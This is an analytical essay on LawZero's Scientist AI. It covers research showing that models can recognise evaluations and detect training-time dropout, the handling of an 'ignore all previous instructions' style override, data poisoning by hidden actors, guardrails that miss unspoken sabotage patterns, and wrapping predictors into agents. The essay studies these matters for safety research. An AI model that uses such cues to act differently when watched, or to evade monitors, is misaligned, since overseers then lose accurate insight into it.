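To predict what happens if the central bank's system publishes 60%, a model only has to believe that the system exists. A different predictor could answer the question just as well. The model needs a further step to believe that it is that system, much as a patient can know that half the people in a drug trial get a placebo without knowing which half they are in. Believing that the system has goals is another separate step. A model could recognise itself in its developers' papers and correctly conclude that it has no goals. It could also read many stories about scheming AI and wrongly conclude that it does have goals.

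### What language models know about themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know about themselves in particular or only about AI in general. They compared nine language models' predictions with their behaviour on nine tests of tendencies such as sycophancy, cheating and lying under pressure. They ran three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows how well each source predicted the situations in which a model would show the behaviour.

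| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The models' predictions about themselves matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. The predictions were also too favourable. When models had only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

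Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. It resembles the central bank's problem, because teaching a model a forecast of its behaviour changes that behaviour.

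Models describe their own traits more accurately when researchers have deliberately trained those traits into them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions according to randomly generated preferences. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, reported these preferences with a faithfulness score of 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe them. An earlier version of the same model made the decisions nearly as well but didn't report the preferences faithfully, so a model can act on preferences without being able to describe them. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after training had made them so, and as less harmful after further training had corrected this.

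Models can also detect some of what happens inside them. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave eight open-weight models two sentences and disturbed the internal activity for one of the sentences. They either added random noise or used dropout, which sets random parts of the activity to zero. All eight models identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. Without examples in the prompt, only two became better at naming the type of disturbance as it grew stronger. Developers sometimes use dropout in training but normally switch it off afterwards, so a model could in principle use it to tell when it is being trained, though the experiment doesn't show that any model does this.

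Models can often recognise evaluations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Sorting transcripts on request is different from noticing a test while taking it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. The true share may be higher, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

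In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Scientist AI "has no situational awareness and no persistent goals". These experiments don't refute that, because they tested language models, mostly ones trained as assistants, and LawZero doesn't intend to build its Predictor from a pretrained language model. But not all such abilities come from assistant training. One of the eight models, Olmo3.1-32B, could already locate disturbances better than chance after learning only to predict text.

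The claim also fits poorly with the 2026 design, in which the Predictor must forecast the effects of its own released answers and so must represent the system that releases them. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the Predictor doesn't need to identify itself with that system and keeps no memory from one question to the next. Researchers could test whether it identifies itself with the system anyway by asking it about the effects of its own forecasts and those of an invented rival with the same readers and track record. A consistent difference between its answers would suggest that it treats itself as a special case.

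### Can a predictor be one of its own hypotheses?

Theories of ideal prediction face a stricter version of the problem. A universal predictor considers every computer program that might be producing its data, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. If such a predictor were itself a program, someone could write a contrary program that runs it, checks which next bit it assigns a higher probability, and outputs the other one.

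The predictor would give each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so encoding $n$ bits with its forecasts would take at least $n$ bits. But if the contrary program is 1,000 bits long and is one of the predictor's hypotheses, encoding the program's output should never take more than 1,000 bits. These two claims contradict each other once the output is longer than 1,000 bits. A predictor that covers all programs therefore can't be a program, and its hypotheses don't include a world that contains it. The government that rescues a bank only when the bank is forecast to fail behaves much like the contrary program.

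*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory in which each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the predicting agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the truth.

To meet this condition, the theory uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. When a probability is exactly at the threshold in the question, the oracle may answer at random. If the contrary program asks whether the next bit is more likely to be 1 than 0, it can get a random answer. The program's output is then a fair coin toss, and a forecast of 50% is correct. No real computer could implement the oracle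 exactly, so the theory shows that self-prediction can be consistent, but not how to achieve it in practice.

In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, a system's own answer is also evidence about what its copies will answer. Suppose five newspapers publish bank forecasts from copies of one predictor. A copy that is about to answer 90% has evidence that the other four will do the same. If it instead calculates the effect of setting only its own newspaper's forecast to 90%, it leaves the other four unchanged and may badly underestimate the panic. Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work. Their method could handle this case by setting all five forecasts at once, but the programmer would have to know that the other four newspapers were using copies.

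## Can a predictor describe agents without acting like one?

The Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². On this account, an apple seems to fall because the ground rises to meet it. A world model trained on the website has to explain why someone wrote this. Ideally it does so without accepting the claim or learning to argue as the Society does.

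### One false claim, step by step

Bengio and colleagues use this claim as an example in their July 2026 paper on the safety of the Scientist AI. Their design handles it in four steps:

1. A program rewrites the sentence as a record that the Society's website stated it in 2025. This step is called contextualization, and the record is a communication act.
2. The claim itself, that the Earth is accelerating upward, becomes a latent variable. It appears in "factual syntax", a form for statements about the world rather than about what someone said.
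3. The Explainer, a second trained model, proposes other statements that might help to account for the record, such as "the Society wants to answer a common objection". It must always include the truth of the claim among its proposals.
4. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and training adjusts these probabilities so that they explain the records better.

When someone later asks whether the Earth is accelerating upward, the Predictor can answer directly or average over several sets of the Explainer's proposals. An instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" also enters the system only as a record that someone wrote those words, so LawZero expects familiar tricks for manipulating chatbots to lose their effect.

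The first step is hard because somebody has to decide which conclusions count as settled, and the Predictor will learn any mistake as a fact. Among observed records, factual syntax is for direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results. Yet Bengio and colleagues also give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but they are conclusions from many measurements. The July paper states what contextualization must achieve and calls for treating most sources as communication acts, but it gives no finished method.

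### Why explain the speaker?

If the web had far more flat-Earth pages, "flat" would follow "The Earth is" more often, and an ordinary language model would learn to write it unless later training corrected this. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that contextualized data don't have this problem, because the model would only learn more from each new page about the people who say such things.

That is true only if the model explains those people correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 new pages contain the claim that the Earth is flat. Existing measurements make a flat Earth so unlikely that assuming one adds 30 bits to the explanation. If the writers are independent, each page takes one more bit to explain if the Earth is round than if it is flat, because people are somewhat more likely to believe what is true. A round Earth then adds 40 bits in total, so assuming a flat one gives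 a shorter explanation. Assuming that one campaign wrote all the pages adds 10 bits, but the pages are then no harder to explain if the Earth is round, so assuming a flat Earth no longer shortens the explanation.

| Explanation | Bits for the assumption | Extra bits for the pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth, independent writers | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Round Earth, independent writers who are mistaken | 0 | 40 | 40 |
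| Round Earth, one campaign | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the Explainer never proposes a campaign, a flat Earth comes out ahead by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. With the campaign included, a round Earth comes out ahead by 20 bits, or about a million to 1. The design forces the Explainer to propose the truth of the claim, but the Explainer must learn through training to propose the campaign. An accurate answer about the Earth can therefore depend on a good account of what some people are trying to achieve.

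Bengio and colleagues expect such explanations to predict better than imitation because they apply more widely. The shape of the Earth helps explain ships' logs, flight times and textbooks in every language. Similarly, a wish to win converts helps explain the Society's posts, videos and speeches, while a rule for reproducing the Society's style helps predict only the Society's own words.

A Predictor can still be used to imitate people, though. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor keeps all the information needed to predict the next word of a text. Someone could ask how probable it is that a post by the Society continues with "flat", ask the same about every other word, and pick one at random according to those probabilities. Repeating this would write the whole post. LawZero goes too far in claiming that the Predictor never learns to imitate goal-directed patterns in human writing.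 A more defensible claim is that it learns these patterns as facts about speakers, and that a question in factual syntax doesn't require it to reproduce them.

### What the July paper proves and assumes

The argument for accuracy rests on two premises about language. The first is that, with enough data, the best explanations will centrally involve facts about the world and not only further facts about what people said. The second is that factual syntax will keep its meaning on subjects where the data contain almost no direct measurements. The second matters most for statements about minds, since no instrument records what the Society's members want. Bengio and colleagues argue informally for both premises and suggest tests, such as asking the same question in both kinds of syntax, in paraphrase and in translation.

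Research on ordinary language models suggests that naming a source isn't enough. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) measured how far 27 models followed claims from a user or a document. When the claim was a bare answer, users had about 85% as much influence as documents. When the claim sounded natural and fitted the context, the figure rose to 97–99%, so the models hardly distinguished between the two sources. These models weren't trained on contextualized data, so LawZero's markers might work better.

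Some of the proofs also assume most of their conclusions. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, become rare as training continues. But they assume that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior, and convergence already makes errors of more than five percentage points rare.

A Predictor is dangerous if its answers would still raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit after a guardrail has withheld the answers that the guardrail estimates to be too risky. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

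The proof is a few lines of algebra, but the result depends on whether both factors are small, and nobody can compute either in practice. To show why the share might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm occurs only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

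They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors may well share a cause. Suppose one Predictor in a million underrates harm whenever a chatbot sounds caring. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be one in a million, however many messages the harm requires. The second factor is just as uncertain. Hardly any random networks have low error, and the theorem compares trained networks with the few that do. Bengio and colleagues argue that training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors, because it never rewards them for the effects of their answers. That is a good reason to expect less danger than from training on outcomes, but it doesn't give a number.

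LawZero describes the paper as a formal argument that depends on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The paper addresses the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, but it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

### A hidden actor behind the data

Many flat-Earthers explain photographs from space by saying that conspirators faked them. Their hypothesis includes a hidden strategic actor who chose the data to influence whoever studied it. A predictor can't rule out all such hypotheses, because a capable enough conspiracy could produce any record, and because some of these hypotheses are true, as with the campaign behind the 40 pages. Bengio and colleagues consider a posterior that explains much of its data through such an actor, perhaps a malicious one.

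Part of their answer is that modelling a malicious agent should make the system more cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden-actor hypothesis fits the data as well as the ordinary one but takes 10 more bits to state, which gives it a probability of about 0.1%. On the ordinary hypothesis, the risk of harm is 0.01% whether or not the system releases an answer. On the hidden-actor hypothesis, releasing the answer raises the risk to 50%. The average risk after release is then about 0.06%, six times the risk of withholding it. A guardrail that allows at most a doubling of risk would block the answer, even though the hidden actor probably doesn't exist.

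This works only if the posterior captures what the actor would do. An actor who planted thousands of false reports that a chemical is safe could make the posterior underestimate the harm. The safety theorem doesn't protect against this, because it uses the posterior's estimate of harm to define which Predictors are dangerous. A Predictor that perfectly matches the mistaken posterior would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude data chosen to manipulate the system and treat the posterior's ability to identify hazards as a separate question, both large exclusions for a system that learns from the web.

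They also expect explanations involving an agent to appear in the Explainer's written traces, where people can inspect them. The Predictor checks each statement in a trace, and training penalises a trace whose statements don't support its conclusion. A Predictor that hid its reasons would therefore have to make many coordinated errors to steer events, and such Predictors should be rare.

### Knowledge without words

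Readable traces can contain only what the system can put into sentences. Extracting everything a model has inferred internally is called eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they solve only in part.

The Scientist AI might be used to check the work of another AI that writes software. The Scientist AI's network could learn that a pattern in the order of commands often precedes sabotage, even though the Explainer can't describe that pattern in a sentence. The trace would then list ordinary, true reasons for the commands, and the Predictor would put the risk at 1%, when the pattern would justify 40%. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but maintains that it won't lie. That may be good enough for a scientist asking about a drug, but in a guardrail, leaving out the pattern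 has the same effect as false reassurance.

The argument from rare, coordinated errors only partly resolves this. It is plausible for a network that follows a secret plan, which would require many well-chosen mistakes. But one missing concept can cause the same mistake in thousands of cases without any plan. The Predictor can also answer without using the Explainer, leaving no trace to read. Lindsey's report that Claude Mythos 5.2 relies less on written reasoning suggests that such answers could become more common, though that model has a different design.

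### From description to action

Now suppose that someone wants to recruit members for the Flat Earth Society and writes a short program. The program takes 20 draft posts and asks the Predictor how probable it is that an expert campaigner would publish each one next. It publishes the most probable, adds the public's replies to the context, and asks again:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\; Q(\text{the expert does } a \mid \text{everything so far}).$$

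Every answer can be an honest estimate, and the Predictor needs no memory or goal of its own. But together, the program and the Predictor pursue new members and change tactics when a post fails. The program supplies the goal and a way to act, and the Predictor supplies the intelligence. A person who reads the answers and acts on them could replace the program, though they would be slower.

The program could also ask how likely each post is to bring in 1,000 members. It would then no longer be limited to what an expert would think of. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could turn the system into an agent in a similar way, by asking it how to reach a goal and feeding it the results of each action. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues accepted that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and they left the safety of such systems to future work.

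LawZero also intends to turn its Predictor into an agent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that similar mathematics can do this while keeping guarantees of honesty. This would answer the practical objection that the world wants agents and the Scientist AI isn't one. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* describes that objection as the biggest until recently. Much of what has to be proved would then concern the program around the Predictor rather than the Predictor itself.

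Agents could also arise from the system's answers. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a reply to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to find the cure. The Predictor can't write such a plan because it returns only probabilities, but the part of the system that generates ideas can, and Fornasiere and colleagues deliberately hold that part to a lower safety standard. The Predictor would have to detect the danger by forecasting what the proposed agent would do.

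### Should users be able to ask about agents?

Fornasiere and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that two restrictions might be enough for a public version. Users could ask questions only in factual syntax, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents. For example, a user couldn't ask what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD.

This would block the program that copies an expert campaigner, but it would also block many ordinary uses. The same overview lists "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" among the questions the system could answer. The answer depends on what drivers, companies and governments do, so a strict ban would rule out the question. It would also rule out forecasts of elections and bank runs, and explanations of why the Flat Earth Society makes its claims. The ban couldn't apply to the guardrail, whose job is to judge what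 other AI systems are doing.

A narrower rule could allow questions about populations and bar questions about what one person should do next. That would keep most uses in public policy and make the campaign program harder to run. But people can make many harmful plans without asking about agents. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm, and the system returns no prediction.

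Withholding an answer can also reveal information. If a user submits 50 recipes and receives low probabilities for 49 of them, the user can infer that the remaining recipe is the one worth trying. The system could avoid this by refusing all such questions before computing the answers, but it would then refuse some harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework assumes withholding an answer is the safer option, and that assumption can fail when a user asks repeated questions like these.

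### Moves and classifications

A reader commenting on a summary of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues challenges the distinction between predictors and agents. In LawZero's terms, a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has none. The reader replies that a classifier trained to rate chess moves by quality would play chess if someone relabeled its top-rated classification as a "move".

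The reader is right about the whole system. Adding code that always plays the top-rated move turns the classifier into a player, and flipping the sign of the ratings would make that player try to lose. But the classifier alone still differs from an agent that wants a particular side to win. Suppose that side's player always chooses the lowest-rated move. An agent that knew this would give the best move the lowest rating. A classifier trained on fixed examples would give the same ratings as before, because its ratings don't depend on how anyone uses them.

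That difference is useful because an agent may work around people's attempts to use its answers safely. The difference offers less protection when a user simply follows the top-rated answer. According to a reply in the same discussion, the danger is a matter of degree. Training a capable system on a company's share price over several years would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, while scoring only the answers themselves is much less likely to.

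The same reader also objects that several world models might fit the data but give different answers to new questions, and a very capable system could choose among them without anyone noticing. Fornasiere and colleagues want the Scientist AI to average over theories that fit equally well, so that an ideal posterior would involve no such choice. A real network only approximates that average, and nobody can compute the exact average to check the approximation.

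### Experiments

The July paper contains no experiments. The experiment on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 was the one with dropout and random noise, which tested existing language models and not the Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail for other AI systems.

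Researchers could test the central idea sooner on a small scale. LawZero doesn't plan to build the Predictor from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues accept that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could provide useful evidence. Researchers could give one copy of such a model 40 false reports about the boiling point of an obscure compound, apparently from independent laboratories, and give another copy the same reports with signs that one company had written them all. If the model explains its sources, the first copy's estimate of the boiling point should move much further than the second's. Both copies should still learn to predict what the next report will claim.
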